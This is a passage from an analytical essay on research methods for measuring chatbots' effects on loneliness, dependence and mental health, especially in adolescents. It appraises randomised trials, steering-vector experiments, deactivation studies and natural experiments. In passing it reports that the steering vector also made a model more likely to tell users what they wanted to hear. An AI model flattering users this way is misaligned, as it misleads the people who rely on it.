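Adjusting for time spent is also a mistake when measuring the effect of the mode. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16, so the mode affected how long people used the chatbot. A comparison at six minutes a day would match typical engaging-voice users with heavier-than-average text users, who were probably keener on the chatbot to begin with. This could make text look worse than it is.

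We can roughly undo the adjustment for daily time. Each extra standard deviation of daily time (about 2.7 minutes, judging by the published confidence intervals) was associated with 0.106 points more dependence. The engaging-voice group used the chatbot for 1.81 minutes more per day than the text group, or 0.67 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.07 points more dependence. Without the adjustment, the engaging voice's advantage over text falls from 0.11 to about 0.04 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

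### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues also found that each extra SD of daily time spent with ChatGPT was associated with about 0.15 SD more emotional dependence, 0.11 SD more problematic use, 0.06 SD less contact with other people and 0.04 SD more loneliness. All these associations would remain significant with the larger standard errors.

This finding comes from a randomised trial, but it is observational because participants decided whether to continue past the five-minute minimum. Lonely participants may well have stayed longer than those with friends to see. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but not for depression or for anything that happened during the month.

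The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any dependence that had developed by then. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. Even if this result were causal, it would be weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day.

### Assignment as an instrument

Random assignment can sometimes reveal the effect of minutes even if nobody assigned the minutes directly. Suppose that half of 1,000 adolescents get a reminder to stop after 20 minutes. They go on to use a chatbot for 40 minutes a day on average and have a mean depression score of 5.8. The other half use it for 60 minutes and score 6.0. If the reminder affects mood only by reducing use, then 20 minutes account for 0.2 points:

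effect per minute = difference in outcome / difference in minutes = 0.2 / 20 = 0.01 points

Statisticians call the assignment an instrument. Adolescents who obey the reminder will differ from those who ignore it, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because researchers compare everyone assigned to get a reminder with everyone who wasn't.

The MIT and OpenAI trial provides the data needed for this calculation, because both mode and topic changed how long people talked. The table uses approximate differences in dependence, after removing the adjustment for minutes as described above.

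| Comparison | Difference in minutes per day | Difference in dependence | Implied effect of an extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | +1.21 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Engaging voice against text | +1.81 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Personal against open topics | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| Non-personal against open topics | −1.10 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

If assignment affected dependence only through minutes of use, all four rows should give about the same answer, apart from chance. But the voice comparisons imply that longer use makes people slightly less dependent, while the comparison of personal with open topics implies that ten extra minutes a day would raise dependence by a full point on a five-point scale. The estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain part of the disagreement, but voice and topic very likely have effects of their own. A warm voice might be comforting or irritating,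 and a daily prompt about gratitude might change someone's mood however long the conversation lasts, yet the calculation attributes all such effects to minutes.

Small differences in minutes make this error much worse. If the engaging voice lowered dependence by 0.05 points because people found it irritating, dividing by the 1.81-minute difference would make this look like a benefit of 0.03 points per minute of use, or 1.7 points per hour. A good instrument has a large effect on minutes and little effect on anything else. A limit on session length would be better than a change of voice, although the interruption itself may upset a girl whose conversation stops mid-sentence.

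### Five strengths of relationship-seeking

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a drug trial with several doses. The experiment varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user's life.

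Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the chatbot was with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant, to find a list that makes friendly replies more likely when added to the model's own lists partway through its calculations. Subtracting that list makes replies colder. They multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

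A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override a chatbot's instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the setting.

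The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, sex and ethnicity. It randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten completed the trial. A second trial gave 1,506 other adults a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

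Participants found the chatbot most engaging and likeable at a setting of 0.5, and less so at 1. Attachment followed a similar curve. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the researchers observed the decline at 1 directly in about 400 people rather than inferring it from a fitted parabola. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, so making such a model somewhat friendlier would probably increase attachment.

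The next table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Ratings fell in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Ratings rose in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking |

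Participants liked the relationship-seeking chatbot less over time but became sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy. They classified the 23% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one.

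That comparison is too strong for the evidence. The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when the conversations were about to end, and people are often sad when something they have done every day for a month is over. The classification also counted any rise in sadness and any fall in liking, however small. Participants with relationship-seeking chatbots became 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, which is better evidence of attachment, whereas a single session had no clear effect a month later.

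None of this made a measurable difference to people's emotional or social health by the end of the month. The difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) was 0.00 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health, which included loneliness, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise, but they compare one chatbot with another, so the differences would still be zero if all five settings had helped or harmed people equally.

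The single-session trial serves as a comparison with very little chatbot use. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after one session (a difference of 0.01 SD), while a month of political conversations seemed to improve it by 0.09 SD. (The confidence interval printed for the second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit it, so one of them is probably a misprint.) However, people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The main trial did randomly assign topics, and people assigned emotional conversations ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned political ones (−0.06 SD).

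This is a true dose-response experiment because it randomly assigned people to several levels of chatbot friendliness. How lonely people already were therefore can't explain the shape of the curve, though it could explain the shape of the social-media curves. But the steering vector also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so some of the effects may come from flattery rather than friendliness.

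Participants at every setting had the same schedule, so time isn't the dose either. The trial tests the effect of making a chatbot friendlier, but not the effect of talking to it for an extra hour. To test that, researchers would also have to randomise the schedule, for example by assigning some people at each setting five minutes a day and others 30.

### Trials in which chatbots reduced loneliness

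*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In one experiment, adults spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

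Scores fell by 6.8 points in the chatbot group and 3.1 points in the YouTube group, but the 3.7-point difference isn't significant. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, working back from the published statistics. The paper says that the chatbot helped more than YouTube because only the chatbot group's fall was significant, which doesn't test whether the two falls differ. The analysis included only 54 people in the chatbot group and 37 in the YouTube group.

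A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how users feel. Nearly 1,400 adults talked for 15 minutes to a caring companion, an unemotional assistant, or a chatbot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but didn't fall with the task-only chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots also left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation than distant ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

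De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which one group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and another only answered questions about loneliness. Two smaller trials lasted longer. One, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, had 296 first-semester university students, the participants closest in age to adolescents. The other, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared Replika with word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises that trial's results for its 183 participants.

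| Trial | Length | Compared with | Timing of the loneliness measure | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Answering the questions only | Right after each chat | Less lonely |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | Texting a peer, or a one-sentence journal | After the two weeks | No better than journaling |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Word games | Over the three weeks | No overall effect |
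| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A more distant chatbot | After the four weeks | No difference |

The trials differ in duration, comparison group and outcome, and the outcome probably matters most. In the week-long trial, loneliness averaged 36.6 before the daily chat and 30.7 after it. The group without a chatbot averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days the paper reports. So people who talked to the chatbot every day were about as lonely before each chat as people who never talked to it. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and at least as fast in the group without a chatbot. The chats relieved loneliness, but there is no sign that the relief lasted until the next day.

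The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which is more careful wording than the working paper's. In a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers claim a benefit only for momentary feelings, over a day and a week.

The results also depend on the comparison group. Using a chatbot reduced loneliness much more than 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but in the student trial it worked no better than writing one sentence a day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Study length explains less of the difference in results, because the drop in loneliness after each chat was almost as large on the seventh day as on the second.

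Sample size may also explain part of the difference. With about 100 people per group, the two smaller trials could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, so they can't rule out a lasting benefit or harm of 0.2 SD.

A trial could largely settle whether the relief from chatting lasts by measuring loneliness right after each chat and again the next morning. This matters for dose-response research because brief relief can increase the dose. If a chatbot makes a lonely teenager feel better for an hour, the teenager has good reason to return every evening, even if the loneliness never goes away.

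### What researchers could assign to adolescents

Assigning teenagers to heavier chatbot use is hard to justify when researchers suspect that it harms them. Researchers can ethically recruit adolescents who already use chatbots and assign changes that are likely to reduce risk. No participant in such a trial would get a larger dose than they had already chosen.

Safer settings are the most promising option. In tests by Mock and colleagues, an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence, but the teenagers were simulated. A trial could give the setting to a random half of real teenage users and measure dependence, mood and time with friends. If the setting helped, the other half could get it at the end.

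Adult trials suggest that the coldest chatbot is not the safest one for a teenager. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, 15.8% of those with the coldest setting felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other settings. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the unemotional assistant relieved much less loneliness than the caring companion. A lonely 14-year-old who gets a brisk reply to a painful confession may be worse off. Researchers should therefore compare moderate settings, such as 0 and the 0.28 of a typical 2025 model, before trying anything as cold as −1.

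Shorter sessions and reminders would tell us more about time. A trial could remind one group to take a break every hour and another every three hours, which would satisfy California's law in both groups. However, if reminders barely change how long teenagers talk, the trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that every ten minutes of daily use adds 0.05 SD of depression:

| Intervention | Reduction in daily use | Expected difference in depression | Adolescents needed per group |
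|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 10 minutes | 0.05 SD | About 6,300 |
| A firm limit on session length | 40 minutes | 0.20 SD | About 390 |

The limit needs far fewer participants but imposes more on them. Some teenagers would get around it by switching to another chatbot, so researchers would have to log their use of every chatbot. As with trials that ask people to give up a technology altogether, researchers would also learn only what happens when use falls. If two years of heavy use have left a boy without close friends, cutting his sessions to 30 minutes won't bring the friends back within a month. A null result could therefore mean either that long sessions do no harm or that the harm is slow to reverse.

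The adult trials offer some useful safeguards. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, weekly debriefings, and an explanation of the study's aims at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical faults. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extremes and found none. A button isn't enough for minors, because a distressed 14-year-old may not press it. A qualified person would need to review worrying conversations quickly, and participants and their parents would have to know about this review before agreeing to take part.

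Excluding adolescents with depression or suicidal thoughts makes a trial safer to run, but a safer chatbot setting might matter most for them. If a trial without them finds that the setting makes no difference, that result applies only to teenagers who were already doing fairly well. One compromise is to include them in trials of safer settings, which should be no riskier than their ordinary use, and exclude them from trials that restrict access, because a chatbot may be the only thing some of them talk to at night.

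## Experiments and events that take the technology away

Researchers can pay existing users of a technology to stop using it, instead of assigning people to use a chatbot. Companies and governments also cut users off for their own reasons, and researchers can sometimes treat those events as rough experiments.

### How a deactivation experiment works

In a deactivation experiment, some existing users give up a technology for a set time, and chance decides which ones. The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid American adults to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Experiments of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

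1. Recruit regular users and find out how much money they would want for staying away. Allcott and his co-authors compared only people who would accept less than $102 for the four weeks.
2. Randomise. In the 2018 experiment, one group stopped and the other carried on. In newer ones everybody stops, and chance decides for how long. Both groups then agree to much the same thing, so the control group has less reason to feel left out and quit.
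3. Check compliance, for example by looking at whether an account is still active.
4. Compare everyone assigned to the long break with everyone assigned to the short one, including those who cheated.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 SD. Participants also used Facebook less for weeks after the experiment ended.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran two much larger experiments before the 2020 election, published in 2026 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. More than 35,000 people took part, according to Northeastern University. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041 SD. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for the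 Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. Young women are the group in these data closest to adolescent girls, but exploratory results often fail to replicate.

### Two trials with children

A Danish trial found a much bigger effect in children. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, randomised 89 families with 181 children. Half the families handed over their smartphones and tablets and cut leisure screen use to three hours a week per person for two weeks. Afterwards, their children scored 1.67 points (about 0.53 SD) lower for behavioural and emotional difficulties than the other children (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.68).

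That is roughly nine times the Facebook effect, but several things could have inflated it. The parents who filled in the questionnaire knew which group they were in. They had also just spent two weeks without their own phones, so they may have paid more attention to their children or been in a better mood. The children were about nine years old on average, and the trial removed nearly all recreational screen use at once. The result therefore supports two screen-free weeks for the whole family, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a 15-year-old alone gave up one app.

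A school trial in Bradford, England, will come closer to that, but it has no results yet. According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), it will run until May 2027 and aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to one hour of social media a day, with none between 9 pm and 7 am. The other pupils will install the same app, but it will only record their use. The main outcome is self-reported anxiety. Amy Orben, who co-wrote the specification-curve paper, is one of the trial's leaders.

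The researchers are randomising whole year groups because social media is, well, social. A girl who loses Instagram while her friends keep it may feel left out, even if she would be better off if they all stopped. The price is statistical precision, since pupils in the same year group resemble each other. With about 136 pupils in each of 33 year groups, and an assumed correlation of 0.01 between pupils in the same year group, 4,500 pupils provide as much information as about 1,900 unrelated ones:

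4,500 / (1 + 135 × 0.01) = 1,915

The smallest difference the trial can reliably detect rises from 0.08 to 0.13 SD. A chatbot trial could avoid most of this increase by randomising teenagers individually.

### What the meta-analyses show

Dozens of smaller experiments have asked people to cut down on social media, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the combined results. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical of claims about media harm, pooled 27 experiments in 2024. The average effect was about 0.09 SD in the direction of harm from social media, which wasn't statistically significant. He concluded that the experiments don't support a causal link.

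Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had averaged experiments in which people gave up social media for a day with others in which they gave it up for several weeks. A heavy user who stops for one day may feel restless and cut off, much like a smoker who has just quit. Haidt and Rausch argued that the longer experiments show a benefit, which the short ones cancel out in the average.

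The arithmetic of this objection is sound. If ten one-day experiments each find that people feel 0.10 SD worse and ten three-week experiments each find that they feel 0.15 SD better, the average is a benefit of only 0.025 SD, which describes neither group of experiments. But anyone who splits experiments by length after seeing their results has a lot of freedom in choosing the cutoff, and the longer experiments also differ from the shorter ones in other ways. Participants nearly always know they have given something up, and most have heard that social media is bad for them.

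Newer meta-analyses have had mixed results. In 2025, Lemahieu and colleagues found no significant effect of complete abstinence on mood or life satisfaction in ten studies. Burnell and colleagues, who also included trials that only restricted use, found a small benefit that same year.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their argument suggests. Ferguson's average of 0.09 SD is larger than both effects in the big Facebook and Instagram experiments. Although his average is not statistically significant, the true effect may not be zero. An effect of 0.06 SD can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. For adults, the best estimate is probably a benefit of 0.04 to 0.10 SD from several weeks away from one platform. There is much less evidence for adolescents.

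### Two weeks without AI

The first experiment to take chatbots away from users appeared in November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, recruited through a site for paid research participants, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. To qualify, participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to abstain for $40 a week. Most used it mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

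A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices. The extension couldn't detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants' honesty about that.

Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 SD (p = 0.028, which implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19). Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. The 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD), and didn't spend significantly more or less time working.

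Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socialising. The increase wasn't significant when averaged over the two weeks (0.13 SD, p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day.

The researchers suggest that giving up a productivity tool like ChatGPT could make people less lonely because they ask other people for help instead, such as asking their mother for a recipe. That's plausible, but only 7.7% of the answers to an open question about social life mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that AI would otherwise have provided. More (18.8%) described seeking out other people in general, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Giving up any absorbing activity on a laptop might have had the same effect.

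### How far to trust the result

By the final survey of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Bonuses probably explain much of the difference, since the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group only $5.71.

Suppose the same kinds of people would leave either group, except that the $80 kept some of them in the 14-day group. Then about one in seven of those who finished in that group would have quit if assigned to one day. To produce the whole 0.10 SD difference at the final survey, these people's loneliness would need to have improved by 0.73 SD more than everyone else's for reasons unrelated to AI. That seems unlikely, but an extra improvement of only 0.08 SD would make the result non-significant. The main analysis also used earlier surveys, and an analysis that weighted for dropout gave estimates of similar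 size, which is somewhat reassuring.

Partial compliance, by contrast, makes the effect look smaller. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who finished abstained completely. If the rest got no benefit, the effect on those who abstained completely would be about 0.12 SD instead of 0.10.

Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, knowing they were being paid to avoid AI. But if they had simply wanted to please the researchers, they would presumably have reported better moods too, and they didn't. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness (0.16 SD) and much less AI use (0.43 SD). Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use, but the records were too imprecise to show that the self-reports were wrong. By the two-week follow-up, 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the 14-day group were missing.

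The result also depends on which outcomes count as the main ones. Zhao and colleagues registered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state in advance and didn't correct for testing both. The simplest correction, doubling the p-value, would have raised it to 0.056.

Participants also had to be willing to stop, which is a harder problem. The 625 participants came from 7,900 ChatGPT users who were screened. Somebody who depends on ChatGPT for work, or for company at night, would want far more than $40 a week to give it up. Such a person might gain the most from a break or suffer the most, and we can't tell which from this experiment. I'd call it decent evidence of a small effect on loneliness in adults who don't mind going without AI, but it included no adolescents.

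### Daily time and tenure

For a dose-response study, the most interesting finding is that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021), while participants' usual daily time with AI made no difference to the effect (0.002, p = 0.97). If both figures are per SD, someone whose length of use was 1 SD above average became about 0.21 SD less lonely, and someone 1 SD below average didn't change.

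This is weaker evidence than it seems that tenure matters more than daily minutes. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for each estimate, so daily time could still have nearly as large an effect as tenure. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.09. Participants also estimated their own daily minutes, which people do badly, while most can remember roughly when they opened an account. Tenure was not randomly assigned, and people who signed up in 2022 differ from people who signed up last winter in age, job and much else.

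### Why stopping may not mirror starting

If a deactivation experiment finds that two weeks without AI reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD, it doesn't follow that using AI had raised loneliness by 0.10 SD. An invented example shows why.

Suppose Ella scores 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale before she gets a companion chatbot. Over a year, using it causes her to drift away from her best friend, which adds 6 points, but chatting every evening takes off 2. Her score is now 44, so the chatbot has made her 4 points lonelier. She then joins a two-week deactivation experiment. She loses the evening relief and her friend doesn't come back in that time, so her score rises to 46. The results would suggest that the chatbot was reducing her loneliness by 2 points.

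Taking a technology away can also overstate its harm, because a two-week break from anything can be refreshing even if the thing does no lasting damage. Age matters too. An adult who learned to cook, write and argue before ChatGPT existed can go back to old habits, but a 13-year-old who has always asked a chatbot first may have no such habits.

An experiment that introduces people to chatbots has the opposite problem, because it can study only new users, who are becoming scarce. Deactivation is therefore the right experiment for parents deciding whether to take a chatbot away, but it is less useful for deciding whether to allow one.

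### Facebook reaches the colleges

Events can sometimes reveal the effect of starting. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two years. Comparing students before and after its arrival would mix up Facebook with everything else that changed, while comparing colleges with and without it would mix up Facebook with the differences between colleges. Difference-in-differences deals with both by comparing changes. These figures are invented:

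| Students with poor mental health | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A, which gets Facebook in between | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| College B, which has to wait | 24% | 28% | +4 points |

College B shows what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 7 − 4 = 3 points. This relies on the assumption that the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, known as parallel trends. The assumption can hold even though College B started out worse. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the two colleges were changing by similar amounts before Facebook arrived.

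In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's roll-out at 775 colleges. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the effect grew with the number of semesters students had had access. This dose-response gradient in length of access comes from the timing of the roll-out, which individual students didn't choose.

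The effect is about the same size as the 0.09 SD improvement from leaving Facebook in 2018, but this is probably a coincidence. In 2004 Facebook was a website of student profiles that people opened on a computer, with no endless feed. It also became available to everyone at a college together, so the estimate includes its effect on students who never joined, whereas paying one person to leave doesn't change what their friends do.

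### Australia's under-16 restrictions

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The law applies at 15 and not at 16, so it ought to provide a good natural experiment, but so far it has barely reduced under-16s' access to the platforms.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of the regulator's official evaluation, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months, and the share using one at all fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of those who still had an account said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being.

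That doesn't show that social media is harmless. If losing every account improved a child's well-being by 0.1 SD, and one child in ten lost them, average well-being would rise by 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take about 157,000 children in each group. These results from the evaluation also have no comparison group, so children's tendency to use more social media as they get older would hide part of any reduction in use.

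Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, did survey older adolescents as well. Their figures for daily social media use fit into the same kind of table:

| Used social media every day | Before | Three months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14 or 15 (restricted) | 77.7% | 69.3% | −8.4 points |
| Aged 16 or over (not restricted) | 80.0% | 88.7% | +8.7 points |

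Difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 17 points, but 9 of those points come from a rise in daily use among the older adolescents, of whom there were only 100. The estimate assumes that daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would also have risen by 9 points without the law, which seems doubtful. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds (51% to 49%), who were also under the law. The groups are defined by age at the second survey, so some of the "unrestricted" adolescents had only just turned 16, and their use may have risen because they could now open an account.

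Barnes and colleagues instead compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, because people a few months apart in age should be otherwise alike. This design, called regression discontinuity, needs weaker assumptions but many people near the cut-off, and they had 49 on one side and 38 on the other. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is so wide that the estimate is essentially uninformative.

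Both studies also include data on whether children moved to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in AI chatbot use in the eSafety data. In Barnes and colleagues' survey, between 23% and 40% of each age group thought they spent less time with AI companions than before the law, and 8% to 12% thought they spent more. Most children kept their social media, so it's too early to conclude that they wouldn't switch to chatbots if they lost it. Surveys planned for the end of 2026 may be more informative if the platforms have started enforcing the law by then.

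### When a chatbot disappears

The closest chatbot equivalent is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company announced in October 2025 that it would do so by 25 November, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited these users to two hours a day at first and lowered the limit in steps.

On paper, a researcher could compare 17-year-old users with 18-year-old ones before and after the change. In practice there are at least four problems:

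- The company announced the change four weeks ahead and phased it in, so there is no clean "before". The falling limit looks like a series of doses, but every minor got the same dose on the same day, so it can't be separated from the date.
- Minors could claim to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the platform's age restrictions as easy to evade with a false age, though the evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal.
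- Age checks can drive away people who were allowed to stay. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) left a companion platform because it wanted to verify their face.
- Teenagers could move to PolyBuzz or another companion app the same evening.

The biggest obstacle is data, because somebody had to be measuring these teenagers' mental health before November 2025. The earlier study of families with the Aura monitoring app included 128 Character.AI users and 172 PolyBuzz users. Even if Aura had measured depression in all of them, a comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.33 SD or more. A large cohort whose members were asked about specific chatbots in autumn 2025 could reveal smaller differences, and it would be worth checking whether one exists.

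Model retirements affect more people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed access to GPT-4o, which some users considered a friend. This changed how the chatbot behaved but not how much time users could spend with it, so it could in principle show the effect of a warmer model. But everyone lost GPT-4o at once, which left no comparison group. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, which creates a rough comparison group, but few 14-year-olds are paying customers.

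Outages have the advantage that nobody chooses or expects them. A few hours without ChatGPT could show whether pupils message their classmates more on a homework night, but that is too short a time to show anything about depression.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to study 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms. It estimated how far distress in the posts jumped when each disruption began, compared with the trend before it. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately. The rise was generally worse when the change disrupted the relationship more severely or came with little help for users.

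The true average may be smaller, for two reasons. Except where users lost access altogether, the researchers included an event only if a negative reaction to it was documented, so they partly selected events that had upset people. Upset users are also more likely to post. Still, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier study of one such event, combined forum posts with controlled experiments to test whether removing a feature causes mourning and worse mental health. Do and colleagues cite it as finding both.

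Distress at losing a companion doesn't show whether having one was harmful or good, since people grieve the end of bad relationships as well as good ones. The distress is still an ethical concern, because a trial that abruptly removes a teenager's companion chatbot could hurt the teenager.

### People who began using Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, examined people taking up a companion chatbot instead of losing one. It identified Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The study matched 1,984 Replika users, by earlier posting habits, language and signs of distress, with three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither.

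Automated classifiers labelled each post. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, which appear to be in percentage points of posts:

| Posts expressing | Against ChatGPT and similar | Against voice assistants | Against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine are statistically significant, and they point the same way with three different comparison groups, which is a good sign. But matching and difference-in-differences adjust only for what users showed beforehand and what stays constant about them. They can't adjust for a new event that both leads someone to a companion and changes their mood. If a man's wife leaves him in March and he downloads Replika in April, his posts will get sadder whatever Replika does. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users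 but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown.

The starting date is also a problem, since a first post in a Replika forum isn't the first use of Replika, and people may join a forum because something has gone wrong. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, near the start of the study's sampling period, so some of the distress may come from losing a companion rather than from using Replika.

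The classifiers were about 90% accurate, but most of the posts they flag for something rare can still be mistakes. If 2% of posts express loneliness, and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both lonely and other posts, it will flag 11.6% of posts, and about five in six of those will be mistakes. Posts about relationships may be wrongly flagged more often, and Replika users wrote more about relationships afterwards.

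The study gives reason to worry, but it is a weak measurement of harm. It also provides little evidence about teenagers, since the researchers didn't know the Reddit users' ages and all 18 people they interviewed were adults.

### A trial for adolescents

A deactivation trial with teenagers is feasible if it doesn't copy the adult trial too closely. One possible design follows.

The participants are adolescents aged 13 to 17 who already have personal conversations with a chatbot at least weekly. Both the adolescent and a parent must consent. As with any trial that restricts access, the researchers should exclude those with recent suicidal thoughts.

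Participants would give up companion chatbots, and personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots, for one day, two weeks or six weeks. Using three lengths instead of two lets the researchers plot a crude curve rather than measure a single difference. The researchers should warn participants well ahead and offer them a person to talk to. In an experiment by Kim and others, described by Do and colleagues, a warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly in more attached users.

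In recent UK government pilots of social media restrictions, which covered 309 households according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, a night-time curfew interfered with homework platforms. A chatbot trial that blocked ChatGPT outright would also interfere with homework. Instead, the trial could give every participant a homework assistant that explains algebra as usual but declines to role-play or chat, and directs anyone in distress to human help. Some participants will try to confide in it anyway, and researchers could use the logs to count how often.

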